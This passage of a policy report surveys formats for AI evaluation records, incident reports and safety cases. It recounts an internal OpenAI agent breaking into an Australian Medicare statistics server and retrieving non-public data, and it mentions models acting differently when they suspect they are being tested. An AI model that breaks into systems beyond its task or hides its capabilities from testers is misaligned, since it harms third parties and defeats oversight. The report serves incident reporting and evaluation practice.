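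With *p* = 0.04 for every item, the formula gives 92.3% agreement. If some items are easier than others, agreement rises by twice the variance of *p*. If half the items have *p* = 0 and half have *p* = 0.08, for example, it is 92.6%. The formula is approximate here because HELM's published files kept one answer per question and the new run kept five.

| Difference | Visible in the common format | Cause identified from |
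|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching used different examples | Yes, from the hashes | Rerunning HELM with old and new library versions |
| Pythia's answers were empty | Yes, from the item file | HELM's own files and source code |
| WikiFact scores varied | Yes | The temperature and answers in the common format |
| Small remaining differences, mostly for Pythia | Yes | Not identified |

The remaining differences could come from the copy of the model, its numerical precision or the software that ran it, but the records did not contain enough information to tell which. A regulator investigating a disputed score should therefore ask for the original logs as well as the converted record.

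Matching by hash also fails when two testing programs word the same question differently, since the hashes of the full prompts will differ. This experiment avoided the problem because both sides used HELM's prompts, but it would probably arise in a comparison of the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B.

### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards are web pages that present these records in a readable form. Their software combines Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. It also matches different names for the same model, metric or benchmark, so that results for "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" appear together. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 matches of each kind and found that 98% were right for models, 87% for metrics and 77% for benchmarks.

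Each card shows four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the record has the temperature and maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it must also have the testing software, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its work.
- Completeness: the proportion of 28 fields that are filled in for the benchmark.
- Provenance: who reported the score, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.
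- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% of the metric's range.

A researcher can see which fields are missing, while a policymaker sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both versions use the same data, so the policymaker's summary can't diverge from the technical record as a separately written one might.

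Across 635 benchmarks, the median completeness was 10.7%, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one field needed for reproducibility. Developers documented their tests less completely than outside testers did. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both groups had reported, outside testers filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields, while developers filled in none.

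Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than the threshold. For GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, reported scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Some of these conflicts may be matching errors. Reuel and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.2, for which one organisation reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 includes models of several sizes, so the scores may belong to different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly matched benchmarks could also inflate the number of conflicts.

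The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, which matters for small tests. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 40 exercises. Two runs with the same setup would differ by more than five percentage points over half the time. A better flag would depend on the size of the test, and the schema already has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals.

A high completeness score means only that the documentation is thorough. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present the score as evidence of a good evaluation, and they avoid giving grades partly for this reason.

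### What a safety evaluation also has to record

The benchmarks in the collection mostly measure how well models perform. A regulator who receives the result of a hacking test needs to know how close the testers came to the model's best performance and whether its safeguards were on. Trying to get that best performance is called elicitation, and it can change a result drastically. The collection includes scores for two models with two kinds of agent software on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

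| Agent software | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model looks less capable than its predecessor when tested with CORE-Agent, but far more capable when tested with Claude Code. If a developer tested a dangerous ability with only CORE-Agent, a regulator could badly underestimate the new model. Money spent isn't a reliable measure of effort, since testing Opus 4.5 cost $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code.

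The Every Eval Ever schema can record an agent's tools, plan, limits and sandbox, but the plan and limits were missing from every agent benchmark result that Reuel and colleagues analysed. The schema has no dedicated fields for how many set-ups the testers tried before choosing one, or whether they trained the model further to improve its performance.

Limits on time and spending can affect the score. The *Eval Set Config Reference* from METR, an independent evaluator, describes how its testing software limits working time and cost for each exercise and caps spending for a whole set of tests. If the tests reach the cap, the software cancels unfinished work without scoring it. If this happened to 10 of the 40 hacking exercises, a model that solved 12 of the remaining 30 would score 40%, compared with 30% if the testers counted the cancelled exercises as failures. A record should therefore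 include both the number of exercises planned and the number scored.

Two results with the same model name, benchmark and metric can also differ in whether safeguards were on during the test. Testers who switch off the filters that screen a model's answers measure what the model can do, while testers who leave them on measure what the whole product lets a user do. The same model might solve 30% of exercises in the first case and 2% in the second. The inference platform is only a hint about whether the filters were on, because a company may offer testers a version without filters on the same servers that its customers use.

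A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, for example by refusing a request that it would otherwise carry out. A reviewer could look for signs of this suspicion in the item file, which can hold the model's messages and any reasoning that the testing software captured. But there is no field for recording what the reviewer finds.

| Information | Place in Every Eval Ever |
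|---|---|
| Tools and sandbox | Yes |
| Limits on the agent's work | Yes, but usually empty |
| Number of set-ups tried | No dedicated field |
| Exercises planned but not scored | No dedicated field |
| Safeguards on or off | No dedicated field |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | No dedicated field, though transcripts may contain them |

Evaluation Cards don't fill these gaps. Under the checklist that Reuel and colleagues drew up from 52 papers, evaluators should describe how they elicited the model's abilities and what they did about models noticing tests. But the cards include only information likely to appear in published results, and none of the fields they take from Every Eval Ever covers safeguards or test awareness. Two other proposals, STREAM and Audit Cards, are frameworks for what a report should contain, and Reuel and colleagues do not credit either with a schema for test-run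 data in their comparison.

Government guidance is also in prose so far. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to specify the configuration of the model or system they tested and to report uncertainty and limitations. Evaluators could follow that advice in many ways. Government AI institutes from several countries discussed best practices for automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), and they would be well placed to agree on more exact fields.

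Every Eval Ever's rule for admitting fields makes it harder to add this information, because somebody must already report a field and others must be expected to supply it. A separate profile for safety evaluations could require it without burdening people who submit ordinary benchmark scores. For the hacking test, the extra part of the record might look like this (the field names are only an illustration):

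```json
{
  "safeguards": {
    "refusal_training": "on",
    "input_filter": "off",
    "output_filter": "off"
  },
  "elicitation": {
    "setups_tried": 6,
    "attempts_per_exercise": 10,
    "further_training": false
  },
  "exercises": { "planned": 40, "scored": 40 },
  "test_awareness": {
    "method": "human review of transcripts",
    "reviewed": 40,
    "suspected_test": 9
  }
}
```

The method field matters because a keyword search and a human reviewer could find very different numbers of suspicious transcripts. The profile should also have a separate value for "not assessed". Otherwise a developer that never looked for signs of suspicion might enter zero, and a regulator would read that as reassuring.

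## Reporting incidents to several authorities and databases

A company may have to report the same AI accident on several forms, each with its own questions, deadline and recipient. The EU has two such forms, and American states have begun to pass reporting laws. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets shared policy standards, has proposed a common reporting framework. Public databases also collect accounts of these accidents, usually from people outside the company.

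### The forms and who has to use them

The OECD framework is the nearest thing to a neutral format for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) compares four existing sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a public incident database, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from the news. Together they had 88 criteria, or items of information, of which the framework keeps 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 fill gaps.

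The 29 criteria fall into eight dimensions: basic facts about the incident (nine criteria), the harm (four), the people affected (three), the economic setting (four), training data (one), the model (three), its task and autonomy (two) and other information (three). Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the names of the system and its developer are optional. Leaving these details optional makes it easier for an outsider to file a report, but harder to tell later whether two reports describe the same event.

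The framework has no deadline, and each country decides whether to adopt it and whether to make more criteria mandatory. Each criterion has an answer format, such as open text or a choice from a list, but the framework has no machine-readable schema.

The first EU form is for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. According to *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a provider has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, or 10 days if somebody died. It has only two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement (one that harms people's collective interests in several member states). The provider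 can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report.

The template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), opens with administrative details, including the authority's reference number, the type of report (initial, follow-up or final) and separate dates for the incident, its detection and the report's submission. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the template has five sections.

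Whether this duty applies today is unclear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since changed its timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty is most likely in force, though it binds almost nobody until December 2027.

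The same amendment, as published by the European Union, changed who receives some of these reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Its software would have to send the report to a new address but could keep using the same form.

The second EU form, which the Commission released on 4 November 2025, is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which covers the incident's start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and the root cause. Reports go to the AI Office and, where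 appropriate, to national authorities. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The legal duty to report these incidents has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, July 2025) lists reporting duties in California and New York as bills. Both states have since passed laws. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons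 the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors review submissions, and annotators then label the incidents using two classification schemes, one with 70 criteria and one with 18. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society, and that public databases of this kind often lack the information needed to learn from an accident.

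A flaw report describes a weakness in a system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for these reports in 2025. For example, a researcher who found that a chatbot reveals private data when given a certain prompt would name the system and version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explain which policy it violates. The report would go to the developer and to other companies whose models might share the flaw.

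| Form | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Incident or hazard | None | Authorities that adopt it | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | On paper, with few or no systems covered |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Yes |
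| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm | None | Database editors | No |
| Proposed flaw report | Flaw | None | Developers | No |

### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that causes actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and the AI Incident Database accepts both harms and near harms. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition inside a system that may later contribute to an incident. A translator that copied "incident" or "hazard" from one record to another would therefore sometimes change the record's meaning.

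The AI Act defines only *serious* incidents and creates no duty to report lesser ones. Suppose an AI agent at a hospital starts to delete patient records, but no patient is harmed. Assume also that the agent counts as a high-risk system but not as a medical device, and that the hospital counts as critical infrastructure.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
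| A technician stops the agent before it deletes anything | Incident | Hazard | No report |
| The agent deletes records and halts admissions, but the hospital restores everything from a backup | Incident | Incident | Probably no report |
| The same, but there is no usable backup | Incident | Serious incident | Report within two days |

The last two rows differ only in the backup. The Act covers a disruption only if it is both serious and irreversible, and the draft guidance gives patient data that nobody can restore as an example of irreversible disruption. If the provider still doesn't know after two days whether the data can be restored from a backup, it should send an initial report anyway.

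California's definition is even narrower and would not include the hospital's lost records. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Even where the EU and OECD definitions look alike, they can classify the same incident differently. The OECD counts a breach of rights as a serious incident only if the breach itself is serious. The AI Act has no such qualifier, so the draft guidance says that only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale should be reportable. But one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person refused a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. A bank's lawyers could reasonably conclude either that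 a single refusal is reportable or that it isn't.

The OECD framework lists human error and intentional misuse among the ways an AI system can be related to an incident, but the EU guidance excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or unexpected use. Some valid OECD reports would therefore have no EU counterpart.

### The Medicare breach in three forms

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare statistics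 server and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records or personal information.

The table shows where the public facts would go in the OECD framework, the EU form for general-purpose models and California's report.

| Public fact | OECD framework | EU, general-purpose models | California |
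|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or 19 June 2026 | Date of first known occurrence | Start and end dates | Date |
| Medicare statistics server, Australia | Country and description | Chain of events | Description |
| How the agent got in | Description | Chain of events and root cause | Description |
| An internal OpenAI agent | System name and developer | Model involved | Internal use: yes |
| No evidence of access to patient records | Severity and harm type | Harm and affected group | Reasons it qualifies: none apparent |
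| OpenAI's apology and new safeguards | Actions taken | Response | No required item |

The account of how the agent got in is easy to transfer because every form accepts prose, but the date is harder. According to Information Age, the breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the prime minister gave the date as 18 June. Both can be right, because it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. But the OECD's field is a plain date, and the EU's high-risk template prescribes the year, month and day, so two correct reports could give different dates. A shared schema should require a time zone.

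Only California has a specific item for internal use. The OECD framework's nearest field is breadth of deployment, whose options range from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment". None of these fits a model in internal training or evaluation, so the submitter would have to choose "other" and explain. A translator that dropped the explanation would lose one of the most important facts about this case.

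The forms conflict most in the severity field. Under the OECD's definitions, the breach looks like a hazard if nobody suffered any of the listed harms, but an incident if the intrusion itself counts as harm to property or as a breach of laws that protect people's rights. It was probably not a serious incident under the AI Act, since it did not irreversibly disrupt anything and there is no sign of serious harm to people or property. The Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests it was serious, though it's arguable whether that category includes an internal model breaking into somebody else's website. Based on the public facts, California's law would not have required a report.

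The number of incidents is also unclear. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. The OECD defines an incident as an event or a *series* of events, so OpenAI could properly have filed one report covering all four systems or a separate report for each.

### Why a shared format can't decide what to report

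Most of these forms are useful to a company only after it has decided that an event is reportable. California, for example, requires a report to include the reasons the event qualifies. The EU's high-risk template has a field for the date the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable, separate from the date it detected the incident.

If a record includes a death and the system is high-risk, software can work out the ten-day deadline and look up the right authority, but it can't judge whether the AI system caused the death. Under the draft guidance, an incident is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis after a wrong analysis by an AI system, somebody has to judge whether the doctor would otherwise have got it right. The guidance's one numerical test, that damage to property should exceed 5% of the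 purchase price, is a minimum, and the authority also has to weigh factors such as cultural significance and the effect on people's livelihoods.

Legislators could reduce the difficulty by agreeing on one definition of an incident, which would probably help companies more than a shared schema would. But authorities collect reports for different purposes. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from past events from holding companies responsible for them, and found that reporting systems in other industries rarely do both, because a company that fears a fine is less likely to report voluntarily. An authority trying to learn wants to hear about near misses, while one enforcing rules needs a short list of events that clearly count. One reason the EU's draft guidance gives for its narrow reading is that it filters out reports that require no action.

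A shared format can separate the facts from the judgements. The company would record once what happened, when and to whom. It would then add a short entry for each law with its conclusion, its reasons and the date of the decision. If investigators later found that the hospital's backup was corrupt, the company could correct that one fact and see which of its conclusions had to change.

### Where the months went in the Medicare case

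Australia's government learned of the breach nearly three months after it happened. Incompatible formats had almost nothing to do with the delay, since OpenAI's notice was a five-paragraph email in plain English that the receiving agency could read without converting anything.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
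| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | The email lay unread |
| 11 to 19 September | About 7.5 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked the report before word reached the prime minister's office |

The first period is the longest, though it may be slightly overstated, because OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August at the latest and may have found it earlier. The team found it while reviewing "billions" of past agent runs after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Better monitoring of the agents might have shortened this period, but a reporting deadline would not have, because the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident.

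OpenAI chose to wait during the second period. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company meant to give the agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of the response. A binding deadline could have made a difference. Counted from 12 August, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. But the breach may not have met the definitions behind those deadlines, and Australia has no dedicated AI safety law yet, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

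A better format could have saved at most the last nine of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. A structured notice with a severity field, sent to an address monitored by software, could have raised an alarm within minutes, and steps to reproduce the break-in might have shortened the checks. But the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and Services Australia still did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

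A schema that requires a root cause and a full list of affected systems could make such delays worse, because it gives a company a reason to wait until it has both. The EU's rules avoid this by allowing an incomplete initial report. A shared schema could do the same with two profiles, one that requires very few fields for initial reports and one that requires many for final reports.

### Duplicates and links between reports

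If a company reports one event to the AI Office and to California, and a journalist submits it to the AI Incident Database, someone who added up the records from all three would count the event three times.

EU law prevents some duplicate reports by limiting who has to file them. Financial firms already report major computer incidents under a separate regulation, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they need to file an additional AI Act report only if the incident involves fundamental rights. The draft guidance describes a similar limit for medical devices. This works only where one legislature controls both duties, so it can't help with an event that must be reported in both the EU and California.

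Duplicates are also useful, because different people notice different things. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the US. Most reports came from one central system, but air traffic service employees supplied 7% of the database's reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Database managers should therefore keep all duplicate reports and link them.

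Finding the duplicates is hard if the reports have no common identifier. A program could match reports by developer, country and date, but the OECD framework makes all three optional. In the Medicare case, the program would also have to allow for dates a day apart and recognise "Medicare data portal" and "Medicare Statistics Reporting Service" as the same thing. The EU's high-risk template has a reference number, but the receiving authority assigns it, so it links an initial report to its follow-ups and not to a report in California.

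A simple improvement would be for the company to create an identifier for the event and put it in every report it sends, much as the mandatory format for reports of drug side effects gives each case a worldwide number. Victims and journalists won't know the company's identifier, so they would use their own, and an editor would link the two later. A record might then include the following (the names and numbers are invented):

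```json
{
  "report_id": "example-lab-0041-r2",
  "event_id": "example-lab-0041",
  "report_type": "follow_up",
  "event_start": "2026-11-03T18:00:00Z",
  "company_aware": "2026-11-20T09:30:00Z",
  "links": [
    { "relation": "same_event", "id": "hospital-agency-773",
      "linked_by": "database editor" },
    { "relation": "part_of", "id": "example-lab-0038",
      "linked_by": "Example Lab" }
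  ],
  "assessments": [
    { "rule": "OECD severity", "result": "incident",
      "reason": "admissions halted, records restored" },
    { "rule": "EU Article 73", "result": "not reportable",
      "reason": "disruption was reversible" }
  ]
}
```

The `part_of` relation handles cases like the four Australian systems. Each system could have its own record within a larger one, so a statistician could count either the break-ins or the episode as a whole. A third relation could connect separate but related events, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare breach that OpenAI discovered because of it. Each link records who made it, so others can challenge it. A mistaken link is worse than a missing one if it leads an editor to merge two records, because one of the events then disappears from the count.

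Good links would also let researchers estimate how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose a regulator has records of 40 incidents and a public database has 60, and 12 are in both. The regulator therefore knows about 12 of the database's 60, or a fifth. If it knows about a fifth of all incidents, the total is about

40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two sources together cover only 88 of the estimated 200 incidents. The estimate assumes that being in one source doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. In practice, a widely publicised accident is more likely to reach both, so the true total would probably be higher than 200. Missed matches would also inflate the estimate. If editors found only eight of the 12 matches, the same calculation would give 300.

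## Exchanging audit findings and safety arguments

Unlike an incident report, which is mostly facts, a safety case is mostly reasoning, so a format for exchanging safety cases has to represent both the evidence and how it leads to the conclusion.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers took up the idea much later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024.

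### The parts of an argument

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw safety arguments as diagrams. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

- A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false.
- A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it.
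- A solution is a reference to an item of evidence.
- A context sets the scope of a claim, for instance one version of a model.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A justification explains why the author chose a particular claim or strategy.

Two kinds of link connect these elements. "Supported by" runs from a claim down to its evidence, and "in context of" attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications. The links must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. An author who has not yet argued for a claim can mark it as undeveloped.

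Some authors use a similar notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) mentions a CAE template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks.

### A claim with two evaluation records and one assumption

Suppose the invented model from earlier solved its 12 of 40 hacking exercises with its filters off. The developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability, so it argues that the filters make the model safe to release. The file below uses the syntax of gsn2x, a program that checks and draws GSN arguments, as described in its *Basic usage*. The attributes `record` and `model_version` are additions of a kind the program permits.

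```yaml
G1:
  text: Users cannot get the model to break into a company network
  supportedBy: [S1]
  inContextOf: [C1]

C1:
  text: Version 1.2, used through the developer's own service
  model_version: "1.2"

S1:
  text: Argument over ordinary requests and attempts to evade the filters
  supportedBy: [G2, G3]
  inContextOf: [A1]

A1:
  text: Attackers have no more skill or time than the testers had

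G2:
  text: The model rarely completes an intrusion with its filters on
  supportedBy: [Sn1]

G3:
  text: The filters stop people who try to evade them
  supportedBy: [Sn2]

Sn1:
  text: Evaluation record, 1 of 40 exercises solved with filters on
  record: intrusion-filters-on
  model_version: "1.2"

Sn2:
  text: Evaluation record, 4 of 500 evasion attempts succeeded
  record: filter-evasion
  model_version: "1.1"
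```

An auditor's software could find several faults in a file like this. If the developer deleted `Sn2`, gsn2x would report that `G3` refers to something that does not exist. If the developer deleted the link too, gsn2x would report that `G3` has no support. The developer might also name a record in the file but forget to send it. The auditor could catch this by comparing the list of solutions with the files received, and the gsn2x documentation includes a short command for this kind of comparison.

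The second record is out of date because it comes from version 1.1 and the claim is about version 1.2. gsn2x has no check for this, but a programmer could add one in a few lines. The GSN standard warns that test evidence from an earlier version of a program may not be relevant to a later one. The old test is probably still good if version 1.2 only corrected a spelling mistake in the user interface, but it is nearly worthless if the developer retrained the filters.

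| Question | Can a fixed check answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does every claim lead to some evidence? | Yes |
| Did the developer send both records? | Yes |
| Do both records concern version 1.2? | Yes, if each one states its version |
| Does the difference in version matter? | No |
| Is the assumption realistic? | No |
| Does the evidence support the claims? | No |

The last question is the most important, and here the answer is bad for the developer. Four successes in 500 attempts is a rate of 0.8%, which sounds low. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability

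1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

The record therefore does more to undermine `G3` than to support it. The file would pass every check anyway, even if the record showed 400 successes. A link in GSN means only that the author asserts that the evidence is sufficient. According to the standard, using the notation "does not establish the truth of that argument".

The developer could make the claim more precise by setting a limit, such as no more than 1% of attempts. Software could then compare 0.8% with 1%, but somebody would still have to decide whether 1% is safe.

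The standard gives human reviewers guidance on questions that software can't settle. They should ask, among other things, whether the evidence covers the whole claim and whether separate items of evidence are independent. In this example, a reviewer might ask whether the testers tried languages other than English, or whether both tests relied on the same faulty program to detect successes. Reviewers should also look for facts that the author left out, which takes knowledge of the subject.

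An auditor would be sensible to use a capable language model, which can generate many of these objections. But the output may change with the model or the wording of the question, so it is closer to a second opinion than to a conformance test.

An auditor who disagrees can record the objection in the same file. Version 3 of GSN added counter-claims, so the auditor could attach "An attacker who tries 100 times will probably succeed" to `G3` as a challenge. The developer would then have to answer it or mark `G3` as defeated.

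### Converting arguments to SACM

A GSN diagram is easy to read but hard to exchange. Feakins and colleagues use a diagram to present their example argument, which is about weapons knowledge and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Anyone who wanted to check the argument's links with a program would first have to type them in.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a neutral format for these arguments. Assurance cases include safety cases and security cases, and a metamodel is in effect a schema for them. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, adopted the first version in 2013. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) describes SACM's use for exchange between suppliers and buyers, and between operators and regulators. The formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026. OMG provides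 the metamodel as an XML file that programs can read.

*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) discusses converters from GSN and CAE to SACM. Most GSN elements convert directly, but strategies do not. In GSN, a strategy such as `S1` is a box between the upper and lower claims. SACM attaches the reasoning to the link instead, so a converter has to rearrange the argument without changing its meaning.

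An assumption can be mistaken for an ordinary claim after a GSN argument is converted to SACM. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) defines GSN as an extension of SACM so that different programs can exchange GSN arguments. In this extension, assumptions have the status "asserted", which a converter to SACM must change to "assumed". The specification notes this but does not give the conversion rules. If a programmer forgets the change, the auditor receives the assumption with no sign that the developer took it for granted.

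The specification also has rules that software can run, and one appears to be wrong. It lists what a "supported by" link may point to but omits ordinary goals. A program that applied the rule literally would reject the links from `S1` to `G2` and `G3`, although GSN allows them. The specification follows version 2 of GSN, so it has no way to represent the auditor's challenge. SACM has a flag for counter-arguments, but the GSN rules require it to be off.

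If these problems were fixed, exchange would let one organisation build on another's argument. A hospital that uses the model could cite `G1` in its own safety case without repeating the tests. The GSN standard advises authors to compare contexts as well as claims in such cases. `C1` covers only the developer's own service, so `G1` does not apply if the hospital reaches the model through a cloud company with different filters.

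### OSCAL for controls and audit findings

An auditor's findings have a simpler structure than a safety case. For each requirement, the auditor records what they examined, what they found and what the organisation has to fix. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a format for such records in computer security. A control is a safeguard that an organisation should have, such as encrypting stored model weights.

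OSCAL's catalogues list controls, and its profiles select the ones that apply in a particular case. An assessment plan sets out what the auditor will test. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* divides the results into observations, risks and findings. For the encryption control, an observation might be that 300 employees could copy the unencrypted weights. The risk would be theft, and the finding would be that the company does not satisfy the control.

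Results can have an expiry date, and a file must get a new identifier whenever its content changes, so the recipient's software can detect outdated or revised findings. According to NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language*, users can trace each finding to the original control and convert files between XML, JSON and YAML without losing data.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts the format to AI by adding 16 properties, including a metric, its threshold and the reason for choosing that threshold. The researchers tried the adapted format on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. In the credit trial, software compared five measurements with their thresholds. A ratio that compared age groups was 0.286, below the required 0.50, so the software recorded a risk and opened a repair task. They did not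 try the format on language models. The lead author founded the company that makes the software.

The credit trial also shows that a pass may mean little. The results give a ratio of 0.818 between men and women, which passes the threshold of 0.80. But the paper also reports rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a ratio of 0.787 and would fail. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not explain the difference, and a file with either number would be valid.

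They also describe OSCAL as mandatory under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government. But FedRAMP reports that it processed more than 100 authorisations under its main procedure in 2025, and that no submission used OSCAL. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) lists users' complaints that OSCAL is too complex, has too few tools and is so flexible that it becomes ambiguous.

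In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring full machine-readable submissions under that procedure. Most commenters worried about the complexity, and FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement to services in the highest security class. Other services could send most of their information as semi-structured text. The expected deadlines for the highest class are May 2027 for new services and November 2027 onward for existing ones.

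FedRAMP also argued against a single universal format, because software can convert one structured format into another. Its proposal would have accepted OSCAL and any public format that at least five approved providers agreed to use. This approach is reasonable for security controls, since the providers all start from the same NIST list of controls. AI evaluators have no such list, and you can't determine what a score means by converting it to another format.

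### The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator

Each EU member state must set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox by August 2027. In a sandbox, a company tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The company, the authority and outside testers may all use different tools, and the authority has to combine their results in an exit report.

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, October 2026) presents open-source software for this job. The software stores automated test results and manual checks, such as a governance checklist, in one data model. The model extends another OMG standard, the Structured Metrics Metamodel, with descriptions of AI systems, datasets, test settings and legal requirements. A tool connects to the system through a plug-in that translates the tool's output into the shared model.

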